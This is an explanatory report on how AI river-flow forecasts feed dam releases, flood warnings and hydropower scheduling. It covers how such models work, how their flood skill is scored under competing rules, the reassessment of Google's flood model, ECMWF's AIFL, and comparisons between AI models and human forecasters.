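# Using AI forecasts and explanation tools to run dams, issue flood warnings and schedule hydropower

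## How forecasts enter decisions about dams, floods and hydropower

River forecasting estimates how much water will pass a given point on a river over the coming hours, days or months. The forecasts help dam operators decide how much water to release from a reservoir, flood forecasters decide whether to warn the public, and power dispatchers decide when to run hydroelectric stations. All three groups have long relied on computer models that simulate weather and water with physical equations. Machine learning models, which learn patterns from past records, now supply some of the same information, and in a few places they also produce recommendations for acting on it.

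### The reservoir and its rules

Most large reservoirs serve several purposes, so engineers divide them into layers. GAO's *Army Corps of Engineers* (2016), a report by the US Congress's audit agency on the country's largest dam owner, describes the usual three. The bottom layer is inactive and collects sediment. The middle layer, the conservation pool, stores water that supplies cities and farms, turns the turbines and keeps the river flowing for fish and boats. The top layer is flood space, which operators keep empty so that it can catch intense rain. Water generates electricity only if it leaves through the turbines, rather than through gates or over the spillway, a channel that carries excess water safely past the dam.

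The more water a reservoir stores, the less room it has for a flood, and whether the water or the room is worth more depends on future weather. In the Chinese city of Ningbo, releasing too much before a storm may leave the city short of water afterwards, while releasing too little may leave the reservoir without room for the flood, according to *Chinese cities turn to AI forecasts, smart radar networks* (2026), a state-media article from Global Times.

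Dam operators have traditionally followed a rule curve, which fixes in advance how much water the reservoir should hold on each date of the year. The US Army Corps of Engineers derives these levels from statistics of past rain. One of its rule curves sets how much water operators release in October and November to protect against floods while leaving enough for hydropower and an endangered fish. The curve is part of the dam's operating manual, which the Corps calls a water control manual, and does not account for next week's weather. A Corps official told Scripps Institution of Oceanography that the old rules at Lake Mendocino in California forced operators to make room for the next storm whatever the forecast.

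A better forecast changes a release only if someone has permission to use it. A Corps district that wants to depart from its manual must analyse the risk and get approval from its division commander, and if the departure lasts more than three years, the district must revise the manual. Revision can be slow and expensive. GAO found that one district had spent about $100,000 on a single section, while another had spent over $10 million and more than 25 years, mostly because of lawsuits. Actual operations can also differ from the approved plan. Officials in one district were running a silted-up reservoir 22 feet above the plan, relying on handwritten notes and staff memory, and had not requested a deviation.

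### From weather to decision

A forecast reaches the control room through a chain of calculations. A weather model predicts rain and temperature. A river model converts them into inflow. Simple bookkeeping then gives the reservoir's future storage:

storage tomorrow = storage today + inflow − release

A hydraulic model, which computes how water moves along channels and over land, shows what a given release would do downstream, and a person then chooses the release.

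Errors pass from one step of this chain to the next and can grow on the way. If a reservoir has 40 million cubic metres of flood space, a forecast inflow of 1,000 cubic metres per second and a release of 400, the operator would expect the space to fill in about eighteen and a half hours. If the true inflow is 1,200, it fills in under fourteen hours, so an inflow 20% above the forecast reduces the available time by a quarter.

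AI is now used at nearly every link in the chain, starting with weather models such as the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS) of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). Lang and Magnusson explain in *AIFS ENS becomes operational* that such a model is trained on past states of the atmosphere, learning to predict each one from the one before, and then forecasts by feeding its own predictions back in. ECMWF still uses a physics-based method to estimate the atmosphere's starting state, but the AI then produces forecasts more than ten times faster than the physics-based system, using roughly a thousandth of the energy. The US weather agency NOAA also runs AI models, including a hybrid that combines AI and physics-based forecasts, and describes their output as guidance for its forecasters.

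Later in the process, AI can replace slow flood calculations. A complete flood-control scenario for Ningbo's Yongjiang River used to take five to ten minutes to compute and now takes five to ten seconds, according to Global Times. The system can therefore refresh its advice every five minutes, which would hardly have been possible with the old calculation. AI also produces the advice, which covers how much water to release now, how much to store later, and how much room will remain at the flood's peak, across 16 reservoirs. Finally, an explanation display may use a method such as SHAP to show how much each input contributed to a forecast, so that the people on shift can see whether, say, yesterday's rain or melting snow accounts for a predicted rise.

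### How an LSTM turns rain into river flow

AI has changed the river model more than any other step. In a process-based model, hydrologists write equations for how snow builds up and melts, how soil fills with water and drains, and how water runs down channels. They then adjust the coefficients until the simulated flow resembles the measured flow. ECMWF has supported European and global flood services with models of this type for over 15 years, according to *AIFL* (2026), its article on its new AI river model.

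The usual AI alternative, a long short-term memory network or LSTM, contains no equation for snow or soil. It has a list of numbers, its state, and a neural network that updates the list at every time step. Google Research's *Hydrological Model*, the documentation of Google's flood model, sets out the daily routine. The network receives yesterday's state, today's weather and a fixed description of the river basin. One part, the forget gate, multiplies each number in the state by a weight between 0 and 1. The input gate then adds something new, and the output gate turns the result into an estimate of flow. For a single number *c* in the state, the update is

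*c*(today) = *f* × *c*(yesterday) + *a*

where *f* is the forget weight and *a* the addition. These weights set the length of the memory. With *f* at 0.5, less than 1% of an old value survives a week; with *f* at 0.99, 37% survives a hundred days. The same piece of arithmetic can therefore keep track of a wet weekend or of a winter's snow, and the training decides which.

Training means running the network on past weather, comparing its estimates with river gauge readings, and adjusting it until it gives the measured flows a high probability. Google Research trained one model this way on records from about 16,000 gauges, covering 1980 to 2023. One model can serve such different rivers because it also receives a description of each basin. ECMWF's model, described in the technical paper *AIFL* (2026), uses 203 fixed attributes covering soil, geology, land cover, climate and human influence.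 The same rain should produce different floods on thin mountain soil and on deep sand, and the attributes let the network learn the difference. An earlier paper, *Towards Learning Universal, Regional, and Local Hydrological Behaviors via Machine-Learning* (2019), built this idea into the network's structure by having the attributes alone determine which parts of the input gate are active in a given basin. Such a model can also forecast rivers that have no gauge, by analogy with similar basins that do, which Google Research gives as one of its main reasons for using machine learning.

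Google's model first processes 365 days of past weather, which brings its state up to date, and then seven days of predicted weather, estimating the flow for each of those seven days. Developers usually train models on reanalysis, a consistent reconstruction of past weather from observations, but a live model has to run on weather forecasts, which have their own biases. ECMWF warns that a model that looks excellent in research papers may perform poorly once it runs on forecasts. AIFL's developers therefore trained it on 40 years of reanalysis and then on real forecasts from 2016 to 2019.

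An LSTM is harder to inspect than a process-based model. An engineer can look up a process-based model's estimate of how much snow is on the mountain, but the numbers in an LSTM's state are unlabeled, and nothing in the update rule above ensures that water is conserved. This doesn't prove that the LSTM's forecasts are worse, but an operator who doubts one has fewer ways to check it, which is much of the reason for explanation displays.

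### The terms in which forecasts come

Lead time is the interval between issuing a forecast and the moment it describes. A nowcast has a lead time of zero. A longer lead time leaves more time to act, but the forecast is generally more uncertain.

A deterministic forecast gives a single value, without that uncertainty. An ensemble forecast shows the uncertainty through the spread of a set of forecasts of the same event. ECMWF's *AIFS ENS v2*, in operation since May 2026, produces 51 forecasts of the world's weather for the next 15 days, four times a day. If each is run through a river model and 10 of the 51 resulting flows exceed the flood level, the chance of a flood is roughly 20%. A river model can also produce probabilities directly, as Google's does, with a long tail towards high flows. Google's public charts show only the median, which the flow is as likely to exceed as not. When the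 median is just below the flood level, the chance of flooding may be close to one in two, so a reader who sees only the median can badly misjudge the danger.

Forecast probabilities are useful only if they are calibrated, meaning that they match how often the events happen. For example, flooding should follow about a fifth of the forecasts that give it a 20% chance. ECMWF's *Machine Learning Process for AIFS ENS* describes how the centre aims for this by feeding random noise into the network during training, so that the network learns to turn the noise into a realistic range of outcomes. But a calibrated forecast can still be unhelpful. A forecast that gave a 1% chance of a 100-year flood every year, whatever the weather, would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't show when the risk was higher than usual.

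That example relies on the return period, the average interval between floods of at least a given size. A 100-year flood has a 1% chance of occurring in any year and about a 26% chance of occurring at least once in 30 years. Two such floods can occur in successive years. It is also hard to test forecasts against rare floods, because a 40-year river record probably contains no 100-year flood.

Testers get most of their evidence from hindcasts, forecasts recomputed for past dates with only the information available then. The last condition is easy to break. Anyone who gives the model the rain that actually fell, in place of the rain that forecasters expected at the time, will get a flattering score. (Google Research also uses "hindcast" for its model's year-long run through past weather, which is a different thing.)

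### Three decisions and who makes them

The same river forecast can feed all three decisions, but the price of being wrong differs a good deal.

| Decision | Who decides | Time available | If the forecast is too low | If the forecast is too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reservoir release | Dam operator, within the operating manual | Hours to days | Too little flood space, then forced releases and flooding downstream | Stored water gone, perhaps a shortage later |
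| Flood warning | Public officials | Minutes to days | People have no time to leave or protect property (a miss) | Needless disruption, and less attention to the next warning (a false alarm) |
| Generation schedule | Power company or grid dispatcher | Hours to weeks | Water passes over the spillway without generating | Promised electricity has to come from elsewhere |

Dispatchers can usually correct a schedule the next day, and officials can cancel a warning, though they lose some credibility, but dam operators can't put released water back. A 30% chance of a flood might therefore justify telling people to prepare but not emptying a reservoir in a dry year.

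AI mostly advises the people who run dams, issue flood warnings and schedule hydropower. *Korea eyes May launch for AI-based flood forecast system* (Lee, 2024) reported that South Korea planned a system to check 223 sites for flood risk every ten minutes and notify officials, who would issue the warnings. Dublin is preparing AI flood alerts up to 21 hours ahead, according to *The most valuable thing we can give people is time* (The Irish Times, 2026). Dispatchers in Ningbo adjust water releases after seeing the AI's recommendations. In Vietnam, *Để AI trở thành "đắc lực" trong vận hành hồ chứa* (2026), from the government news site Báo Điện tử Chính phủ, describes AI proposing release scenarios for the responsible authority to consider. It cautions that AI may fail in extreme rain beyond its training data, and that operators should combine it with measurements and the approved operating procedures.

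The role of forecasts in hydropower decisions is less clear. Xinhua's *AI-driven green energy helps secure China's summer peak power supply* (2026) calls the model introduced in July at a hydropower, wind and solar base on the Yalong River a "commander" and says it calculates the basin's power generation over the next few dozen days. Yicai Global (2026) says that what appears to be the same model supports forecasting, dispatch and market trading, which suggests a more limited role. In the United States, Upstream Tech reports that the Bureau of Reclamation, a federal dam operator, has used its AI inflow forecasts for flood control at Folsom Lake and power scheduling at Lake Estes, though this is the vendor's own account. Adoption across the industry remains low. *AI-Enhanced Hydropower Systems* (Varadharajan, Ajami, Brodie and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to doubts about unproven technology,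 difficulty getting data, cybersecurity concerns and a lack of agreed performance measures.

The clearest exceptions are in warnings and aid. Google sends flood notifications straight to phones in the area at risk. Google's *SOS Alerts FAQs* describe a warning level, usually set from past floods, and an extra confidence threshold for notifications, but do not mention staff reviewing messages before they go out. *Advanced Flood Hub features for aid organizations and governments* (Diaz and Royz, 2025) reports that the International Rescue Committee, an aid organisation, built Google's forecasts into the trigger that released cash to 3,000 households in Nigeria's Adamawa State. Another charity, GiveDirectly, set its trigger at a forecast of flooding across 20% of a community's area, but its staff also checked the forecasts against what residents saw. With a trigger, people still make the decision,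 but they make it months earlier, when they choose the threshold.

Automated systems were acting on forecasts before current AI, and the best-known examples use simple rules. The Maeslant Barrier, which protects Rotterdam from storm surges, closes automatically when the predicted water level there exceeds three metres above the Dutch reference level, though a team stands by to intervene (Rijkswaterstaat, *Maeslant Barrier*). On a much smaller scale, a stormwater pond near Tampa, Florida, automatically released almost 70,000 cubic feet of water ahead of forecast rain. ENR's *Public Private Link Automates Stormwater Pond Management* reports that this did not make quite enough room for the 2.8 inches that fell in an hour the next day. The head of the company behind the system was satisfied with that result at a port, but said that a pond in a flood-prone neighbourhood would need a more cautious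 model.

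## Testing whether an AI flood forecast is accurate enough to act on

People have to check an AI river forecast against past floods before using it to change a dam release or issue a warning. The result depends heavily on the scoring rules. When hydrologists scored the same set of Google's forecasts under two sets of rules, the model missed 66% of 10-year floods under one and 94% under the other.

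### Hits, misses and false alarms

A tester first chooses the flow that counts as a flood, then compares the forecasts with gauge readings. Suppose a river had 20 floods during the test period and a model predicted 30, of which 12 happened.

| | Flood happened | No flood happened |
|---|---|---|
| Model forecast a flood | 12 hits | 18 false alarms |
| Model forecast no flood | 8 misses | All the remaining days |

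Precision is the share of flood forecasts that came true, here 12 out of 30, or 40%. Recall is the share of real floods that the model forecast, here 12 out of 20, or 60%. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In this example F1 is 0.48. F1 stays close to the lower of precision and recall, so a model can't get a good score by doing well on only one of them. If floods occur on 1% of days, a model that forecasts a flood every day has a recall of 100% and a precision of 1%. The ordinary average of the two is about 0.5, but F1 is 0.02.

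None of these scores uses the bottom right cell of the table, which counts correct forecasts of "no flood". On a river that floods three days a year, forecasting "no flood" every day would be right more than 99% of the time, so an operator can learn almost nothing from plain accuracy. F1 counts a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, and few people who issue warnings would agree with that.

Precision also falls as floods become rarer, even if the model is just as good at telling flood days from ordinary ones. Suppose a model flags 90% of flood days and wrongly flags 1% of other days. If one day in 20 is a flood day, the model will produce 450 hits and 95 false alarms over 10,000 days, for a precision of 83%. If one day in 1,000 is a flood day, it will produce 9 hits and about 100 false alarms over the same period, for a precision of 8%. *Hapi* (2026), a paper on a continental river-forecasting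 model, therefore treats F1, which depends on precision, as a fair way to compare models at one flood level, but not to compare skill between levels. The low precision still matters to people who receive the alerts, because more than 90% of those alerts would be false alarms.

### How Google scored its model

Nearing, Cohen and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known test of an AI flood model in *Global prediction of extreme floods in ungauged watersheds*, using the first version of Google's global LSTM. They split records from 5,680 river gauges into groups by gauge, trained the model on all but one group, tested it on the group left out, and repeated this until every gauge had been tested. They also kept the test years out of training. The scores therefore show roughly how well the model works on a river that was not in its training data.

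The benchmark was GloFAS, the Global Flood Awareness System, a process-based model that ECMWF runs for the European Union. ECMWF staff co-wrote the paper. The comparison gave GloFAS some advantage, because its scores included rivers and years that its developers had used to calibrate it.

Three choices by Nearing and colleagues shaped the scores. First, they defined floods using flow thresholds, which they calculated twice for each gauge, once from the measured flows and once from the model's simulated flows. *Distributed Hydrological Modeling in the Feature Space* (2026) describes a common way to calculate such thresholds: fit a statistical curve to the highest flow of each year, then read off the flow that has, for example, a 10% chance of occurring in any year, which is the 10-year threshold. Second, Nearing and colleagues counted a hit if the measured and modelled flows crossed their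 respective thresholds within two days of each other. Third, they looked only at return periods from 1 to 10 years.

Under these rules, Google's model did better than GloFAS. Its nowcasts had higher F1 scores than those of GloFAS at 70% of gauges for 2-year floods. For 10-year floods, they scored higher at 49% of gauges and at least as high at 76%. For 1-, 2- and 5-year floods, the model's F1 scores five days ahead were as good as those of GloFAS nowcasts. The claim that AI can extend reliable warnings by five days is based on this result.

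"Reliable" here means as reliable as GloFAS, which isn't a very high standard. For 5-year floods, Nearing and colleagues report that Google's model had an average F1 of 0.46 in the Southwest Pacific, its best region, and 0.21 in South America, its worst. GloFAS's scores ranged from 0.15 in South America to 0.32 in Europe. If the model had an F1 of 0.21 on a river, with equal precision and recall, it would miss about four in five floods, and about four in five of its alerts would be false.

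### The reassessment

Li, Razavi and colleagues (2026), in *When are AI models ready for deployment?*, used Google's published code and model output but changed how the model was scored. Their team included staff from the river forecasting services of Alberta and Manitoba. Across 5,065 basins, they set flood thresholds from measured flows, applied them to both the measured and modelled flows, and counted a hit only if both crossed the threshold on the same day. They also added 50- and 100-year floods. Only about 260 of the basins had a 100-year flood on record, so they pooled the rare floods from all basins and calculated a single score.

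All the results are for nowcasts, which should be the easiest case. The table shows the share of real floods the model missed and the share of its alerts that were false.

| Return period | Missed, Google's rules | False alerts, Google's rules | Missed, stricter rules | False alerts, stricter rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 66% | 68% | 94% | 93% |
| 50 years | 79% | 79% | 95% | 98% |
| 100 years | 86% | 83% | 94% | 99% |

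Under the stricter rules, 1% of Google's alerts for 100-year floods were correct. GloFAS did worse with every set of thresholds Li and colleagues used, so Google's claim to have beaten it still holds. But Li and colleagues argue that GloFAS is the wrong comparison for judging whether Google's model is ready to use. Many places already have models calibrated to the local river, which often outperform global ones, and GloFAS was designed to supplement those local models.

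With Google's thresholds and a two-day margin (left half of the table), the model missed two-thirds of 10-year floods and six out of seven 100-year floods. Even an operator who fully accepts Google's method therefore has no grounds for relying on this model alone in a rare flood.

Li and colleagues argue that rare floods matter because Zambia's plan for early action uses a 20-year threshold, and because the size of a flood determines whom to evacuate and where to send help, even after the first alert. Google might object that rare floods matter less because aid plans usually start at a lower threshold, so a 50-year flood will already have set them off. Flood size matters even more for a dam, because the release depends on how much water is coming.

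### Which rules suit which decision

Model-based thresholds can correct for a consistent error. If a river's true 10-year flood is 1,000 cubic metres per second and a model always runs 20% low, the model's own 10-year flood is 800. When a real flood reaches 1,050, the model gives 840. That forecast counts as a hit against the model's threshold of 800, but as a miss against the measured threshold of 1,000.

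For a village downstream, the forecast seems accurate enough to act on, because it correctly predicted a one-in-ten-year flood and an alert would have been right. For a dam operator, the problem is that the forecast inflow is 210 cubic metres per second too low. Over a day, that error amounts to 18 million cubic metres of unexpected water, which would fill nearly half of a 40-million-cubic-metre flood space.

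ECMWF also uses separate thresholds for its own AI river model. *AIFL* defends them as consistent with the model's output and as a way to avoid relying on sparse or uncertain gauge records, but warns against reading the model's peaks as true discharge. Li and colleagues accept that such thresholds have legitimate uses, but object that they hide errors in the size of flows when used to test whether a warning system works. In their example, a model reproduces an event almost perfectly but is still marked wrong, because its flow is above the model's threshold while the river's nearly identical flow is below the threshold based on measurements. This can happen only if the model's error varies from flood to flood, as real errors do.

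Where there is a gauge, an operator can test whether the model's error is steady. If the model is always 20% low, dividing its forecasts by 0.8 removes the error, and the corrected forecasts should do well against measured thresholds. If they don't, the error wasn't steady, and the use of separate thresholds hid a real weakness in the model.

The two-day window is harder to defend for a nowcast, because it gives credit to a model that shows a flood today when the water rose two days ago, too late to evacuate anyone. Li and colleagues distinguish this timing error from lead time, the useful notice a forecast gives before a flood. When they changed only the timing rule, the model's median F1 for 5-year floods fell from about 0.42 to below 0.20.

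Same-day matching is a harsh test with daily data, though, because a flood that the model puts one day late counts as both a miss and a false alarm. *AIFL* points out that weather data follow universal time while many gauges record local days, so the same storm may fall on different dates in the two records. Some of the 94% are therefore probably floods that the model did simulate, but a day early or late. Scores that accept matches within one day would show how many. A day's error may be tolerable on a large, slow river, but on a small, steep one the flood could be over by then.

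It is less clear what this means for the alerts people receive from Flood Hub, Google's public flood site. Google's help pages don't make clear whether the past floods used to set its warning levels are measured or simulated. On a river with no gauge, the warning level would have to come from simulated flows unless local officials supplied one. Both studies scored simulated flows rather than notifications, which must also meet Google's confidence threshold, so the 93% figure is not the false-alarm rate of Google's phone alerts. The figure also describes an earlier model. According to PreventionWeb, a disaster-risk information site, an upgraded version now powers Flood Hub.

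Google does not appear to have published a reply to the reassessment, although Li and colleagues thank Nearing's team for comments on a draft. *Importance of scientific rigour in validating machine learning models* (Razavi, Li and colleagues, 2025), an earlier conference abstract by some of the same researchers, was harsher. It described "multiple critical flaws" that misleadingly inflated the model's skill. The 2026 paper presents the same problems as subjective choices whose effects Google should have tested. It cites other research that found weaknesses in LSTM river models, but does not try to judge the LSTM itself.

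### Google's version 2

In April 2026 Google researchers (Cohen, Amira and colleagues) published a preprint on the new model, *Extending Medium-Range Global Flood Forecasts*. It doesn't cite the reassessment or report any precision, recall or F1 scores. Scoring the model on floods by both sets of rules would have been a natural answer.

They tested version 2 on 1,223 basins for the years 2016 to 2023, using the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency (NSE), a standard score for river models:

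NSE = 1 − (sum of squared forecast errors) / (sum of squared differences between the measured flow and its average)

A perfect forecast scores 1. A forecast no better than always predicting the river's average flow scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. Squaring the errors gives large ones extra weight, so floods count towards the score. But a single number for eight years of daily flow can't show whether a forecast crossed a warning level, or on which day.

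The main result is that version 2's forecasts were about as good as version 1's nowcasts six days ahead on rivers whose records had helped train the model, and one day ahead on rivers left out of training. In both cases, a statistical test found no significant drop. A drop is still possible, though a large one would have been hard to miss with more than 1,200 basins.

Much of the improvement came from better weather forecasts. Version 2 uses predictions from GraphCast, an AI weather model from Google DeepMind. For rivers left out of training, the median NSE seven days ahead was 0.37 for version 1 and also 0.37 for version 2 without GraphCast, so the new network and larger training set did not change it. Adding GraphCast raised it to 0.48.

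With GraphCast, the forecast's rises and falls matched the real river's more closely, but the forecast flows varied less. Cohen and colleagues explain that AI weather models usually learn by minimising squared error, which tends to smooth the weather out at longer lead times. A smoother forecast may well have lower flood peaks, and the effect would be strongest several days ahead, where version 2 has its greatest advantage. The paper doesn't measure peaks, so the size of this effect is unknown.

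On rivers left out of training, version 2 had a smaller advantage over version 1 where lakes and reservoirs covered more of the basin. This matters to dam operators because many dams sit downstream of other dams, whose operators decide when the water arrives.

The open review of *Extending Medium-Range Global Flood Forecasts* (2026) raised most of these points. One reviewer, Dai Yamazaki, considered the paper publishable after revision, but asked whether version 2 had used local records from some rivers where version 1 had none. If so, part of the six-day gain comes from those records and shouldn't be expected on rivers without them. The other reviewer, Wenzhong Li, argued that the paper tests a model of daily river flow and not a flood warning system, which would also need water levels, flood maps and alerts. He added that small basins usually need hourly forecasts. He also asked why the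 paper reduced the model's probabilities to a single average before scoring them, since that leaves their calibration untested.

Oliver Konold and Karsten Schulz, hydrologists at BOKU University in Vienna, commented that the 2024 paper had at least scored individual return periods. They asked for measurements of the errors in peak flow and timing, and for a count of threshold crossings, and noted that Google had already released most of the data needed. The journal's executive editor objected separately that the code was on a site unsuited to permanent archiving, and warned that the review couldn't continue until the authors fixed this. In early November 2026 the discussion page still showed no reply from them.

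Version 2 probably models river flow better than version 1, but it is still unclear whether it correctly predicts more floods and how many false alarms it gives.

### ECMWF's AIFL

ECMWF published flood scores for *AIFL*, its own LSTM, in an August 2026 article. The article reports that the model raised no false alarms at any return period up to 50 years but missed some floods, especially the rarest.

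The technical paper, which ECMWF's researchers revised in July, reports less reassuring results. They tested AIFL on about 2,000 basins from 2021 to 2024, using separate thresholds, as Google had done, but with strict same-day matching. At return periods up to 5 years, no more than 15% of alerts were false. From 10 years upwards, the results table shows no false alarms but also no detected floods, which means the model raised no alerts. With thresholds from measured flows, 71% of its 10-year alerts and all of its 50-year alerts were false.

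The paper's conclusion still credits the model with catching a third of 50-year floods, which the table contradicts. Until ECMWF publishes the counts behind the percentages, "no false alarms" is best read as a sign that the model seldom forecasts an extreme flood. The measured-threshold result looks better than the 93% that Li and colleagues found for Google's model for 10-year floods, but the two tests used different rivers and years, and AIFL had trained on records from its test gauges. AIFL matched or beat the first version of Google's model at 43% of 1,218 gauges in a direct comparison of general river-flow skill.

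The paper's case study shows how much a flood's severity rating can depend on the threshold used. In January 2024 Storm Henk flooded parts of Belgium, and at Straimont, on a small river draining 182 square kilometres, the flow peaked at about 57 cubic metres per second. AIFL had forecast a flood six days earlier, with a first estimate of around 50. The flood was roughly a 5-year event according to the gauge's record, but a 20-year event or worse according to the model's simulated record, whose 20-year threshold was about 30% lower than the measured one. ECMWF's article describes it as a 20-year event.

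Straimont was an unusually bad case, since the simulated thresholds averaged about 90% of the measured ones across the test basins. But an emergency plan that starts at the 20-year level would have started there under one definition and not the other. The next day's forecast was also too high, at about 70 cubic metres per second against a measured 53. With separate thresholds, that counts as a false alarm at the 20-year level, although the headline result was that there were no such false alarms.

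### What an operator should ask for

An operator can't judge from global averages how well a model will do at one dam. Nearing and colleagues tried to predict from maps of climate, soil and terrain where GloFAS would beat their AI model, and failed. Their predictor chose the AI model in 70% of the cases where GloFAS was better. They were better at predicting where their own model would score above or below its average, and it tended to do worse in dry basins. The only dependable way to choose between two forecasts for a river is to compare them on that river.

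Testing a flood forecast requires local hindcasts. Google has released past simulations and forecasts for about a million locations, partly so that people can check them against their own gauges. Each lead time needs its own score, because operators who need three days to make room for a flood behind a dam should look at the three-day score. AIFL's flood scores, for example, come from weather forecasts made one day ahead. With forecasts made further ahead, its median NSE fell below zero after day five, which means that at the typical gauge the river's long-term average flow would have been a better guide.

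For each large flood in the record, the operator can then check the percentage error in the forecast peak, how many hours early or late the peak was, and the error in total volume. The timing error may matter most to a warning service, and the volume error to a reservoir operator. Daily averages are too coarse for a small river, where a flood can last only a few hours. If the flow is 300 cubic metres per second for three hours and 50 for the rest of the day, the daily average is 81, and a model could forecast that average perfectly without giving any hint of the flood.

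Rare floods are the hardest to test because records contain so few of them. Thirty years of records contain about three 10-year floods. A model that predicts two of the three has a recall of 67%, but a poor model that predicts only 30% of such floods in the long run would do at least that well about one time in five. Suppliers should report counts as well as percentages. An operator can get more evidence by scoring all floods above the 1- or 2-year level, pooling rare floods from similar rivers, as Li and colleagues did, and examining the largest local floods individually. If the record contains no 50-year flood, the local test can't show how well the model would forecast one.

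The last request is for a comparison with a simpler method and with the operator's current one. The simplest method is persistence, which assumes that tomorrow's flow will equal today's. It is hard to beat a day ahead. In the tests reported in *Hapi*, persistence had higher recall than the AI model for the rarest floods at 24 hours. It also did better for 20-, 50- and 100-year floods on a score designed not to depend on how rare the flood is. But persistence can't predict the first day of a flood, so a useful test scores the start of each flood separately.

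Comparing an AI forecast with the one the dam's operator already uses matters more than comparing it with GloFAS, because a model can be more accurate than GloFAS almost everywhere in the world and still be worse than the one a dam has used for years. The existing forecast may come from a calibrated local model, a national agency or a forecaster who adjusts the numbers by hand. Both forecasts should be tested on the same floods at the same lead times, with thresholds from the same gauge.

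## Comparing AI forecasts with expert forecasters at work

Dam operators in the United States often use river forecasts from a River Forecast Center, a regional office of the National Weather Service (NWS). Hydrologists there run a process-based model and correct it by hand. Two research teams have compared AI models with the forecasts these offices issued, and their results seem to conflict. In California and Nevada, the forecasters did better than the AI model up to four days ahead. In the upper Midwest, they did better for only the first 12 to 18 hours, after which the AI model did better.

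### What a forecaster does on shift

River forecast centers normally have staff on duty 16 hours a day, seven days a week, and up to 24 hours a day when they expect moderate or worse flooding, according to the National Weather Service's instruction to the centers, *River Forecast Center Operations* (2021).

Staff start by combining rain gauge readings with radar and satellite estimates into one map of what has fallen, and check it for errors. They also receive rain forecasts from other weather service offices, and adjust them where necessary before putting them into the river model. Each centre decides how many hours of forecast rain to use, depending on the typical storms in its region. Users may not realise that the river forecast leaves out any rain due after that cut-off, so centres are instructed to look further ahead when moderate flooding is likely.

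Checking data can take up most of a hydrologist's time in some NWS offices, according to *Challenges of Operational River Forecasting* (Pagano, Wood and colleagues, 2014). Pagano spent 16 months visiting forecasters in 24 countries. In one of the paper's examples, ultrasonic river gauges often measure the top of a passing barge instead of the water. A simple program that deletes sudden spikes would remove the barge readings, but it might also remove readings from a real flash flood.

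When a model's simulation of a river differs from measurements, US forecasters manually change the model's parameters or its state, which is its running estimate of conditions such as soil moisture and snow. European forecasters more often adjust the model's inputs or outputs, and prefer automatic methods for correcting the state. An old National Weather Service training module had students change the model's state and see how the predicted flow changed.

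The forecaster's choice of correction affects later forecasts. Suppose gauges have recorded 40 millimetres of rain and the model turns a quarter of it into runoff, or 10 millimetres, but measurements of the river show that 20 millimetres ran off. The gauges may have missed half the rain, or the soil may have been wetter than the model assumed, so that half the rain ran off. Either correction makes the model match the river now. But if another 40 millimetres falls tonight, correcting the rain gives roughly 10 millimetres of new runoff, while correcting the soil gives 20. A forecaster who knows that a gauge has been faulty, or that it rained all last week, has some basis for choosing.

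Forecasters also reject output that doesn't make sense and allow for things the model leaves out, such as a dam release, a broken levee or a blocked drain. Pagano and colleagues show a French forecaster on the phone to a dam manager about an expected flood, and a channel in Giza where rubbish blocks the bridges during floods and diverts water into nearby neighbourhoods.

All this work doesn't guarantee a good forecast. Pagano and colleagues cite a 2007 study that found no improvement in the skill of US operational flood forecasts despite decades of investment.

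### Two comparisons

*The Value of Forecasters-in-the-Loop in Real-Time Flood Forecasting* (Tran, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared machine learning models with the forecasts of the California Nevada River Forecast Center at 50 locations from 2012 to 2022, with lead times of 1 to 96 hours, according to Eos, the American Geophysical Union's news magazine. The forecasters' system did better at general river forecasting and at flood alerts, even when the AI models were given the rainfall that actually occurred and the forecasters had to rely on biased weather forecasts.

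Eos adds that the AI models could do better at very short lead times, but that their accuracy declined quickly. A likely cause is that recent river readings gave the models a good starting point, which mattered less with every hour, and that the models were weaker at simulating how the basin would respond. A bad weather forecast can't cause such a decline in a model that already has the true rainfall.

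Tran and colleagues conclude that human expertise is irreplaceable in operational forecasting. The centre's forecasts did beat AI, but they combine a process-based model, checked data, contact with other agencies and a person's judgement, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of human judgement. Scoring the same model with and without the manual changes would show how much the person adds.

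In *Knowledge‐Guided Machine Learning for Operational Flood Forecasting*, McEachran, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) tested their own network, the Factorized Hierarchical Neural Network (FHNN), against official NWS forecasts in the Midwest. The forecasters were more accurate for the first 12 to 18 hours after issuing a forecast, and FHNN was significantly more accurate after that. An earlier version, *Knowledge-Guided Machine Learning for Interpretable Operational Flood Forecasting* (2024), reported that FHNN became more accurate at 18 hours when both sides used the same imperfect rainfall forecast.

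FHNN automates something close to what the forecaster does by hand with the model's state. *Hierarchically Disentangled Recurrent Network for Factorizing System Dynamics of Multi-scale Systems* (Ghosh, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) describes the design. Three LSTMs process about six months of past weather and river flow at fast, medium and slow timescales. The slow one is for processes such as snowpack, since snow that falls in December can affect the river in April. The network combines their results into an estimate of the basin's present state. Another LSTM starts from that estimate and uses the weather forecast to predict the flow for the next seven days in six-hour steps. "Knowledge-guided" here mainly means that the design accounts for the different speeds of processes in a basin.

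| | California and Nevada | Upper Midwest |
|---|---|---|
| Study | Tran and colleagues | McEachran and colleagues |
| Rainfall given to the AI | At best, the rain that actually fell | The same forecast the forecasters used |
| Shortest lead times | AI sometimes better, according to Eos | Forecasters better for 12–18 hours |
| Longer lead times | Forecasters better, up to 96 hours | FHNN better |

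The two studies therefore disagree at both ends of the forecast period. The AI models in California performed best in the first few hours, when FHNN was behind.

### Why the results differ

Unequal rainfall data can't explain why AI forecasts did worse than the experts' in California, because the AI had the better data. If anything, that advantage makes the conflicting results harder to reconcile. Rainfall data may still have helped FHNN. River Forecast Centers adjust rainfall forecasts before using them, so if FHNN received the adjusted version, part of its success came from the forecasters' work. An office that replaced its forecasters with the network would then lose some of that accuracy.

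There is better evidence that the model's design matters. Ghosh and colleagues tested several models on 14 basins in the North Central River Forecast Center's region, mostly over the years 2012 to 2019. An LSTM given only weather data had an average Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency of 0.62, where 1 is perfect. Adding the latest river flow raised the LSTM's average to 0.73, and FHNN averaged 0.79. Most of FHNN's improvement over the weather-only LSTM therefore came from the river readings, and a smaller part from its more elaborate structure. That structure could change the result of a close comparison, but an average gain of 0.06 probably isn't enough to reverse a clear loss at every longer lead time.

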